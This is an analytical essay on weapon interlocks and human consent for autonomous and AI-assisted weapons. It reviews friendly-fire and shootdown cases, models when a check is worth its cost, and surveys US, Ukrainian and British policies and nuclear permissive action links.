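Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq hours before and expected retaliation. Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north. As a result, its direction readings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. Although the rules barred him from firing without approval, he fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft.

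Iran, the state responsible for the attack, conducted the investigation, and the victims' families have rejected much of it. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It likewise concluded that the operator had probably acted on his own, but blamed Iran's authorities for the conditions that made this possible, including the decision to leave the airspace open.

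If Iran's account is right, the operator was instructed to get the command centre's consent before firing, but nothing in the launcher enforced this. When the link failed, the frightened operator had seconds to act and treated the lost link as a reason to decide alone, as critics of interlocks predict armies will do. An interlock that physically required a signal from the command centre would have saved the airliner, but it would also have left the unit defenceless if the danger had been real and the link had been down.

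#### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile.

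Houthi forces had just attacked with drones and missiles, sooner than the crew expected. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, and the people on watch did not know it was failing again. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's displays labelled the two jets "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the captain gave the order to fire.

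The ship therefore had operator consent to fire, and that consent was the mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge the decision forcefully and poor cohesion across the carrier group. The investigators also concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him. The crew also failed to use its power to stop the engagement promptly. Air Force Times reports that the responsible watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in the ship-defence software that many of its warships use.

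IFF failed in both the Tornado and the Gettysburg cases, and it has a weakness that repairs cannot fix. It blocks firing only when a friendly aircraft answers. Enemies do not answer, so the weapon must be able to fire without a reply, and any equipment fault can make a friendly aircraft look like an enemy. Unlike a check on speed or position, IFF cannot be designed to block firing when data are missing. A speed limit might have cast doubt on the Gettysburg's target, because a jet slowing to land usually flies more slowly than a cruise missile. But the crew was also watching for drones, which are slower still, so it could not have excluded all slow objects.

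None of the weapons in these accidents is known to have used a neural network to decide whether to fire, so we cannot tell from them how one would have performed. The death counts also don't establish which kind of failure is worse. Forty-one people died on the Stark and the Hanit because the ships' defences stayed off. The weapons that fired wrongly killed 180 people, 176 of them on one airliner. Missiles that a gun stopped in time, like the one that nearly reached the Gravely, rarely lead to an inquiry.

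### The Iran war of 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 has produced more cases of both kinds of failure, though the inquiries are incomplete. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, local time, and all six crew survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack.

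That sounded like another Patriot accident, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later described accounts that a Kuwaiti fighter launched three missiles at the jets while responding to Iranian drones. Neither government had confirmed which weapon was responsible, according to Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances*. If those accounts are right, a pilot approved the shots, and human consent again failed to prevent a mistake.

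On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military calls "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot ejected and is in good condition. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet, and that the Pentagon has decided to stop using the term "friendly fire". The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile attacks, and Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes the command as describing a "highly dynamic operating environment". It is not yet publicly known which safeguard failed.

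In the deadliest attack on American troops in the war, an Iranian drone killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March. Radar and other defences did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026) reports that it was a jet-powered Shahed. The army's investigation assigned no blame, and a survivor has asked Congress for an independent one. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* describes the army's report as nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted, so much of the evidence remains secret. But no interlock was involved, and a weapon cannot fire at something that no sensor has found, whoever or whatever makes the decision. If learned software could have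 saved the soldiers, it would have done so by picking the drone out of the radar clutter, which confinement still allows.

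## When a weapon with fixed checks performs as well as one without

The accidents on warships and at missile batteries show that false blocks and wrongful engagements both kill people, but they do not show how to weigh one against the other. A small model can at least show which quantities matter, though its numbers are illustrative because no army has published the real ones.

### The break-even point

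Suppose a learned component recommends many attacks, of which a share q are valid and the rest would be wrongful engagements. An interlock blocks a share b of the valid attacks and a share c of the wrongful ones. (These letters are unrelated to those in earlier formulas.) A valid hit is worth V to the army, and a wrongful hit is a loss of L on the same scale. For simplicity, every attack that goes ahead hits.

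Without the interlock, a recommended attack is worth on average

qV − (1 − q)L

With the interlock, it is worth

q(1 − b)V − (1 − q)(1 − c)L

The second amount is larger, and the interlock therefore pays, when

(1 − q) × c × L > q × b × V

The left side is the harm that the interlock prevents, and the right side is the value of the hits it loses.

If q = 0.95, b = 0.05 and c = 0.8, then 95 of every 100 recommended attacks are valid. On average, the fixed check stops 4.75 of these and four of the five invalid ones, so the weapon does better with the check when L exceeds about 1.2V.

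If the check is instead operator consent over a link that works 40 per cent of the time, link failures block 60 per cent of both valid and wrongful attacks. Even if the operator approves every valid request that gets through, b = 0.6. If the operator rejects three-quarters of the wrongful requests that get through, c = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. This interlock loses 57 hits and prevents 4.5 wrongful engagements, so it is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 12.7V. Among civilians, where q might be 0.5, the same interlock loses 30 hits and prevents 45 wrongful engagements, so it is worthwhile if L exceeds about 0.67V.

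An army can also choose not to attack. The last column of the table gives the value of L above which using the weapon does more harm than good.

| Interlock | Hits per 100 recommendations | Wrongful engagements | Interlock pays above | Weapon does net harm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed check, q = 0.95 | 95 without, 90 with | 5 without, 1 with | 1.2V | 19V without, 90V with |
| Consent over a poor link, q = 0.95 | 95 without, 38 with | 5 without, 0.5 with | 12.7V | 19V without, 76V with |
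| Consent over a poor link, q = 0.5 | 50 without, 20 with | 50 without, 5 with | 0.67V | 1V without, 4V with |

If L is between 19V and 90V, the fixed check is what makes the first weapon worth using.

Engineers measure similar quantities in civilian systems. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define a monitor's safety gain, its availability cost and the hazard that remains. In the model, these are (1 − q)cL, qbV and (1 − q)(1 − c)L. They warn that results for one network in one setting may not hold for another, so an army could not assume that b and c measured in a field of tanks would apply in a town.

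Making a check stricter usually raises both b and c. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) treats the decision to engage as a choice of cut-off for the evidence. In its example, one object in five is a target, and a mistake on a non-target matters two-thirds as much as one on a target. The best rule is to engage only if the evidence is at least 2.7 times as likely to come from a target as from something else. The cut-off should be higher if targets are rarer or L is larger. Designers can loosen a fixed check until it does more good than harm, but they can't adjust a jammed link this way, and it keeps b at 0.6 or more whatever the operator does.

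### How common real targets are

The value of q depends partly on the mix of objects the weapon meets. With m proper targets and d other objects, of which the network accepts shares r and f as before, the break-even point is

L / V = (m × r × b) / (d × f × c)

Doubling the civilian traffic therefore halves the value of L above which the fixed check is worth using. On the road described earlier, with two military lorries for every 98 civilian vehicles, q is about 0.48, and the check is worth using when L exceeds 0.06V. Even if most civilian vehicles passed the check and c were only 0.1, it would be worth using when L exceeded 0.46V.

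*REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for military software, tested an autonomous agent in 215 simulated configurations. The agent recognised people and vehicles well and usually accomplished its mission, but it scored poorly at not marking targets near bystanders, even in easy settings. The benchmark's developers concluded that nobody should deploy the agent where civilians are likely to be.

### When a false block can cost the ship

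In point defence, V is the value of the ship multiplied by the chance that the missile would otherwise hit it. Suppose a missile threatens a frigate with 200 people aboard, and the likely mistake is a friendly jet with a crew of two. If L is a tenth of V, and q and c are 0.95 and 0.8 as before, the check pays only if

b < (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1) / 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The check may wrongly block fire at no more than about one real missile in 240. The check in the first example blocks fire at one in 20, which would be far too many. If ten missiles arrived and its errors were independent, it would have a 40 per cent chance of blocking fire at one or more of them, compared with about 4 per cent for a check that wrongly blocks one in 240.

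A simple rule about speed and course may well be reliable enough for the weapon to perform as well as one without checks, because an attacking missile can hardly avoid flying fast towards the ship. A rule that needs several working sensors or a data link may not be. A second layer of defence also helps, because if the rule wrongly blocks a shot, the ship is lost only if that layer fails too.

The same gun needs a different check when missiles are rare. If only one in 100 of the objects it would fire on is a missile, the unchecked gun does more harm than good even when L is a tenth of V. If the likely mistake is shooting down an airliner, L may be as large as V or larger, and the check can justifiably block more shots.

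### When a false block costs one drone

An army that sends cheap drones in large numbers may get another chance at a target. A false block then means using another drone rather than losing the target's full value. The next table uses the first two sets of figures, on the assumption that every blocked drone is lost, the target stays where it is, and each new drone has a fresh chance of getting through.

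| Interlock | Drones needed for 100 hits | Wrongful engagements | Extra cost of each one prevented, at $500 a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 5.3 | – |
| Fixed check | 111 | 1.1 | About $670 |
| Consent over a poor link | 263 | 1.3 | $20,000 |

On these assumptions, even requiring consent over a poor link is cheap by military standards. But a jammer beside the target would block every drone that needs a live link there, however many the army sent. A false block would then lose the army the full V again.

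A blocked drone may also be able to continue searching. Jacques, in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, points out that each attack by a search munition uses up the munition. A wrongful attack therefore also loses whatever the weapon might have found next. If that chance is worth K, the interlock pays when

(1 − q) × c × (L + K) > q × b × (V − K)

With K at 0.3V, the break-even point for the fixed check falls from 1.2V to about 0.5V.

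### Decoys

Decoys lower q, but hitting one wastes a weapon and usually harms nobody. Suppose that 100 recommended attacks include 60 on real tanks, 35 on inflatable ones and five on civilian vehicles, and that a drone is worth V/50. A check stops three of the attacks on tanks, half of those on decoys and four of those on civilian vehicles. The check is worthwhile if the harm from attacking a civilian vehicle is valued at more than about 0.66V. Without the decoys, the threshold would be 0.75V, so decoys make little difference if the check stays the same.

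Engineers may respond to decoys by making the check stricter. Suppose they also require a warm engine, and the check now stops 90 per cent of attacks on decoys but also a quarter of those on real tanks, because some are parked with cold engines. The stricter rule saves 14 more drones but misses 12 more tanks, and the break-even point rises to 3.6V. That trade might make sense for a missile that costs nearly as much as a tank is worth, but not for a $500 drone. Decoys can therefore protect real tanks even without fooling a drone, if they lead engineers to make the check too strict.

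An enemy can also raise b by keeping real targets where the check will reject them. Because the check is fixed, a trick that works once will keep working until someone changes the check.

### Errors that the check and the network share

The first example assumes that the check stops 80 per cent of the network's mistakes. But engineers might have measured that rate on objects in general, and the objects that fool the network may fool the check too. If a share s of the network's mistakes have a cause that also defeats the check, the share it stops, c, falls to 0.8 × (1 − s). The break-even point doubles to about 2.4V when s is a half and rises to about 12V when s is nine-tenths, which is nearly as high as for consent over the poor link.

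Shared errors can also reduce b. Fog might keep both the network and a heat sensor from detecting a tank, but the network would then not recommend an attack, so the sensor would have nothing to block. If the check were a second copy of the same network, given the same picture, b and c would both be near zero because it would block almost no hits and prevent almost no mistakes.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor, and that engineers must look for failures with a common cause. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that a monitor can go out of date as sensors degrade or surroundings change. Engineers who retrain the network need to measure c again, even if they have not changed the check, because the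 new network makes different mistakes.

Operators also share errors with the machine. A drone pilot, for example, usually sees the same video as the software. Douer and Meyer assume that the operator and the machine draw on uncorrelated information, and suggest that this may hold if one uses optical signals and the other electromagnetic ones.

### What trials have measured

Nobody appears to have published q, b and c for a weapon in service, but some experiments measure something close. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests monitors for a network that helps aircraft land by camera. Two monitors together cut the hazard score from 0.202 to 0.127 but reduced availability by 0.275. If these scores are shares of all images, c was about 0.37 and b about 0.34. With q at 0.95, such a check would be worthwhile only above about 17V, close to the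 point where the unchecked weapon is no longer worth using. One monitor, which rejects images unlike the training data, also rejected corrupted images that the network could still read.

Simple identification checks did much better in a Canadian defence experiment. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 people play a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified video game. With either a rifle-mounted device that lit up for friends or a map of friendly positions, players shot fewer friends and more enemies than they did unaided. False blocks would have reduced the number of enemies shot. It probably rose because players hesitated less once they could rule out a friend. In a second experiment, a ten-second delay in the map made players shoot significantly more friends, even when they knew about the delay.

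The model leaves out this benefit because it compares the same recommended attacks with and without the interlock. *Who Goes There*, a study by the US Congress's technology office, makes a similar point about whole armies. They avoided using fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area mainly because they feared hitting their own aircraft, and better identification could allow new tactics.

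Results for operator consent vary widely. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones within seconds, then gave them advice that might be wrong. When the cadets could check wrong AI advice against a picture guide, they switched to it about 8 per cent of the time, after statistical adjustment. That suggests c is at most 0.92, since some cadets will have made the same mistake unaided.

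Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials. If b were that high, requiring consent would greatly reduce the weapon's performance even with a perfect link. However, the figure appears to include cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change, because the calculation uses 516 trials, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

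*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much less encouraging results. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or civilian, and had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people changed their answer 58 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in another. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. They were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

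The cadets had something to check the advice against, whereas the people in Holbrook and colleagues' study had only a fading memory. With a perfect link, q at 0.95 and b at 0.05, requiring consent is worthwhile when the harm from a mistake exceeds about 1.0V if operators catch 92 per cent of mistakes, or about 2.4V if they catch 40 per cent. So an operator with independent evidence and a good link can do about as well as the fixed check in the first example.

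*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) comes closest to comparing human approval with automatic engagement. Twelve people each controlled four simulated strike drones. The three people whose software acted unless they objected scored best overall. In the busier session, they significantly outscored the three whose software roughly needed their consent to act. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the consent group's result mainly to a display that tempted people to keep rearranging the schedule. Operators who did everything by hand did not score significantly worse than the veto group, and an earlier study by Ruff and colleagues found consent better than a veto.

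Across all four groups, participants destroyed eight targets that their orders had already removed from the list, seven of them in the busier session. The veto and manual-control groups made more of these errors than the others, but with so few people and errors, the difference was not significant. The trial is too small to show whether automatic engagement raises the rate of wrongful attacks.

### Disagreement about L

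People disagree about L, so even perfect measurements of q, b and c would not settle whether to use an interlock. With q at 0.95, someone who sets L equal to V should reject both the fixed check and the requirement for consent over the poor link. If L is 5V, only the fixed check is worth having, and if L is 15V, both are. A minister whose country is being invaded and a family living beside the road may choose very different values without either miscalculating. L also varies between attacks, because the wrongful target could be a haystack, a friendly tank or a school bus.

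*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that an autonomous system run many simulated scenarios and use them to calculate how much weight to give to protecting its own force and to proportionality. Its example assumes that the weapon can already score both reliably. The weights would still depend on which scenarios the designers chose and how they scored them, so the disagreement about L would become a disagreement about those choices.

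Another approach, which avoids choosing L, is to set a limit on wrongful engagements and pick the weapon that scores the most hits within it. If the limit is 2 per cent of attacks carried out, the unchecked weapon in the first example fails, because 5 per cent of its attacks are wrongful. The fixed check passes at 1.1 per cent, and so does consent over the poor link at 1.3 per cent. The fixed check is the better of the two because it keeps 90 hits out of 95, while consent keeps only 38. People who think a person must approve every attack would still reject the fixed check.

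## When militaries keep the checks and when they remove them

Armies don't publish how much weight they give to avoiding a wrongful engagement, but their rules and habits give a rough idea. The United States has had written rules the longest. Ukraine bans fully autonomous operation, but tests there seem to break the ban. Other weapons, some without machine learning, help explain why armed forces add interlocks or resist them.

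### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons when it appeared in 2012, according to the defence website War on the Rocks. That version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, as they can under jamming, the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could therefore finish attacking a tank its operator had selected, but could not search for a new target.

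The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such sentence. Its closest provision is a general requirement that a weapon complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it has to stop if it can't stay within those limits.

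The change probably matters less than it seems. A drone built to choose new targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, and the directive requires senior officials to approve any such weapon unless it is exempt. But the old sentence gave engineers a rule for how a weapon must behave when it loses contact, while the new text is mainly about how its users intend it to work.

The main exemption from senior review is for defence against sudden or mass attack. It covers an autonomous weapon if an operator supervises it, it fires only at equipment, and it protects a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The operator must be able to stop the weapon but need not approve any shot. The table applies these provisions to some examples.

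| Weapon | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finishes an attack on a tank its operator marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone designed to search for its own target after losing its link | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, firing at missiles while the crew can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Base gun that fires automatically at approaching soldiers | Autonomous, supervised or not | Yes |

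The directive already treats jamming and time pressure differently. When missiles are seconds away, it allows a weapon to fire without the operator's consent, provided the operator can veto the shot. When jamming cuts a drone's link, the software may choose a new target only if senior officials approved that design beforehand.

The 2023 revision blurred this division slightly by extending the exemption to defences networked with a base but located elsewhere, and to the defence of unmanned vehicles and vessels. The supervisor of a gun on an unmanned boat may be 50 kilometres away, and a jammer could block the supervisor's veto, which the exemption depends on. The gun would still count as operator-supervised, because the definition depends on what the gun's designers built it to allow.

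### The review and the waiver

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and that the weapon's makers have tested it, or plan to, against enemy countermeasures. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

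The directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. It does not specify whether retraining a network counts as a substantial difference. Ukrainian engineers retrain their networks often. An army that reviewed a weapon after every retraining could hardly keep up, but if it never did so, the approval might soon apply only to software no longer in use.

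The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the reviews, not the separate duties to test the weapon, have lawyers examine it and let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But most requests from units under fire would probably count as urgent. A legislative provision recorded by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the secretary to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

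Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator, and explains how to get one approved. War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. On that reading, the human judgment that matters is the decision to authorise force before the weapon is deployed.

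### A revision that is overdue

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an updated directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but there is no public sign of a text newer than the 2023 version.

The memorandum could make the revised rules looser or stricter. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines to mean that someone can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Nobody can monitor a drone that has lost its link, so under a strict reading the American rules would restrict jammed weapons more than they do now.

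CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes broadening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include command software. Such software might choose a target and send an ordinary missile at it, while the missile itself would have no autonomy worth reviewing. The change makes sense for confinement, which depends on whether a learned component can cause firing, regardless of where the computer is.

Congress may also act, and a law would be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite in 90 days. The Senate's defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reports, though it doesn't define those levels. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports of incidents. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 rewrite, is not very worried about a revision, because he trusts the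 military to want reliable weapons, but he would welcome a law that put a human at the centre of decisions to use force.

### Ukraine's ban

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media. The same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for using autonomous weapons. Both reports can be true if the ban is a working rule and no wider policy defines autonomy, sets tests or names an official who can grant exceptions.

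It is also unclear whether "interception" means any strike or only attacks by drones on other drones. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine officially fields no weapon that can select and engage targets without a person, and that it has supported UN resolutions emphasising the human role.

The reported "Terminator mode" trial of 2024 and the later test strikes on Crimea appear to conflict with the ban. If those accounts are right, either the ban has unpublished exceptions, the ministry does not count tests as operation, or people ignored the ban.

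The distinction between testing and use is a weak point in the American rules too. The directive requires its second review before fielding, which it defines as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". An army that tries a new weapon on real enemy soldiers is plainly using the weapon, but it can also call the attack an experiment. Ukraine has a stronger reason than most countries to blur that distinction, since its front is the only place where it can test a drone against jamming as Russia uses it in combat.

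### Patriot after 2003

The US Army tightened control of Patriot after the system shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic, a design suited to a heavy missile attack, which did not occur. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training accordingly.

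Several pressures favored tighter checks at once. The dead included an ally's airmen, and pilots had come to fear the batteries. In the same campaign, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar, believing it was targeting the jet. Tighter checks also added little risk, because so few missiles were coming that a crew could usually delay firing safely.

Giving operators a larger role helps only if they can perform it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, complained in 2017 that their training still did not prepare them well enough to supervise such an automated system. An interlock that depends on a skilled operator can therefore weaken through poor training, even if no one decides to remove it.

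### Brimstone's second seeker

Brimstone, a British missile, gained an interlock because of the kind of war Britain was fighting. Its makers had designed it to destroy columns of tanks. An aircraft could release it towards an area, where its nose radar would search for objects whose echoes resembled those of armoured vehicles. If it found none, it would destroy itself. The missile entered service in 2005 and relied on programmed signatures; nothing published suggests that it used a neural network.

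British forces could not use this version in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to control the attack. There were no enemy tank columns to find, and civilians and friendly troops were often close to the target. In 2008 the defence ministry ordered an urgent modification that added a laser seeker. A person points a laser at the target, and the dual-mode missile homes in on the reflected light, using its radar to help hit moving targets.

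A laser is a good interlock under jamming because radio noise does not affect it. But someone has to keep it pointed at the target, and cloud or smoke can block the beam. The RAF accepted these limits and used the new version widely over Libya in 2011.

In 2022 Britain gave Ukraine Brimstone missiles to launch from trucks, and the first batches were reportedly the older, radar-only kind. The targets were once again columns of armour. The technology had not moved steadily towards more or less autonomy. In the break-even model, Afghanistan had a low q and a high L, while the open country around a Russian armoured column had a high q and a low L.

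### Locks on nuclear weapons

The best-known case of resistance to an interlock concerns American nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code, which higher command can withhold. It involves no machine learning, but like operator consent, it depends on a message that may not arrive.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where members of Congress had found lightly guarded weapons on allied aircraft. Some officers objected that a lock might fail or a code might arrive too late. The navy left these locks off its missile submarines for decades, partly because a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio. In 1994 a Pentagon review called for coded controls on all American nuclear weapon systems, including submarines, by 1997.

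Papers from the 1960s that the BBC publicised in 2007 show that Britain's navy also objected to locks, on the grounds that they would imply senior officers might disobey orders. That objection does not apply to a neural network, which cannot take offence.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had left the locks on its Minuteman missiles effectively useless until 1977. The air force told Congress in 2014 that this was untrue. Blair had first-hand experience, but no published document settles the matter, so his account is weak evidence that commanders defeat locks they dislike.

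The documented part shows that a military may refuse an interlock for decades when it expects the link to fail and believes that one failure could be disastrous. Such a refusal can also end, as it did when the navy accepted coded controls on its submarines after the Cold War, when the danger of a surprise attack had fallen.

### Losses, prices and software settings

The table sets these cases beside the two recent ones from Ukraine.

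| Case | Direction | Likely reasons | What enforced the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in Europe, 1962 | Tighter | Fear of losing control of weapons abroad | Coded lock |
| Missile submarines, until the 1990s | Resisted a lock | Unreliable link, fear of surprise attack | Crew procedures |
| Patriot, after 2003 | Tighter | Friendly deaths, few enemy missiles | Procedures, displays and training |
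| Brimstone, 2008 | Tighter | Civilians and friendly troops near targets | Laser seeker |
| Ukrainian test, 2024 | Looser | Jamming | Apparently a software mode |
| Russia's V2U, 2025 | Looser | Jamming, unreliable phone link | Modem, later left out |

Six cases chosen partly because they are well known cannot establish a cause. They can still count against some explanations.

Heavy losses alone cannot be enough to make a military remove the checks. Ukraine has lost many soldiers and has fewer to spare than Russia, yet it keeps its official ban on removing the checks, while Russia appears to have gone further. Losses are also a reason to use remote control. *Defining Autonomy* reports that when Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. A drone would have needed no rescue, even if a person had chosen its targets.

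Cheap drones give militaries a reason to keep the checks and a reason to remove them. Interlocks are easier to accept when a false block wastes only a $500 drone. But an army with thousands of cheap drones soon runs short of people to operate them. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike with one FPV drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors and jamming, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the engagement decision. Confinement lets an army automate most of these jobs, and the commander becomes the bottleneck only when few people remain in the crew.

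The Pentagon is preparing for weapons in such numbers. On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine the services' drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to start work by October 2027. Its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The mission statement does not address who approves an attack. Leaders who measure success by cost and quantity may come to see approval as a delay, but so far that is a guess.

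A limit that exists only as a software setting is also easier to loosen. Brimstone needed a new seeker before a person could guide it, whereas a drone that already recognises tanks and steers itself may need only an update before it can attack them without being told to. Small Wars Journal warns that the Pentagon built its rules and purchasing around hardware, and that commanders could make such practices normal before policymakers have decided whether to allow them. The directive requires protection against tampering, but it also requires that engineers be able to reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly. Fast reprogramming helps with removing a limit as much as with correcting a dangerous error, so much depends on who may authorise the change. Nuclear locks keep that authority outside the unit that holds the weapon.

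A military can loosen control by changing its doctrine and leaving the weapon as it is. Hepworth and colleagues argue that "meaningful human control" assumes close supervision of simple machines and keeps armies from getting the full advantage of better ones. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which an officer sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves the rest to the machine, much as a good commander trusts a subordinate. Losing the communications link then matters less, because the machine already has its orders. But this style of command relies on mutual trust and shared understanding, and they judge that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts.

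### Accidents and allies

Patriot's accidents led to tighter control, but many other accidents have not. People were already making the firing decision when the USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in 2024, and the navy spent its money afterwards on fixing faulty software. No one has reported a change in Russia's practice since its drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Accidents may have the most effect when they kill a force's own people or its allies, and when the force has to answer to someone outside it.

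An American strike on an Iranian girls' school early in the 2026 war is a partial test of that idea. NOTUS reports that the military mistook the school for a military site, reportedly because of outdated data, and that the strike drew scrutiny to the AI used in targeting. Lawmakers have since proposed limits, but the Senate's bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS published its report in the summer. Outdated data would also have misled a careful operator, so the accident supports checking databases more than it supports adding an interlock to a weapon.

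Allies have influenced the written rules more clearly than what happens at the front. Brimstone's restriction came from rules for a coalition war, and Britain's losses added to the pressure over Patriot. Kennedy's locks also concerned allies, but because Washington worried about who might get hold of its weapons on their soil. According to Small Wars Journal, highly autonomous American weapons are likely to cause friction in coalition operations unless allies agree on definitions and limits. Ukraine's dependence on foreign money and arms may help explain why it keeps a ban that some of its own drone makers dislike, though no official has given that as the reason.

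### What the enemy does

Armies most often cite the enemy's behaviour to justify loosening control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some senior American leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. CSIS argues that caution has a disadvantage, because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. However, its paper concludes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that plans, navigates, finds its target and chooses how to strike without help, and that Russia has only come closest. CSIS recommends experimenting in American training exercises, which would not require removing interlocks in combat.

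Ukraine's reported test came months before the first known combat use of Russia's V2U, so Ukraine wasn't copying the V2U. The test stayed secret until 2026, so Russia may not have known about it. Both armies faced heavy jamming, which could have led each to the same idea separately. The later strikes on Crimea might be a response to Russia, but jamming could also explain them.

A small model shows when an arms race would follow. Suppose that removing the checks gives an army a military gain G and costs it S in wasted weapons, friendly deaths, civilian deaths and lost support. If its enemy removes them too, the army suffers a further harm H. Removing the checks pays for each side if G > S, whatever the other does. Both end up worse off than if neither had removed them when

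S < G < S + H

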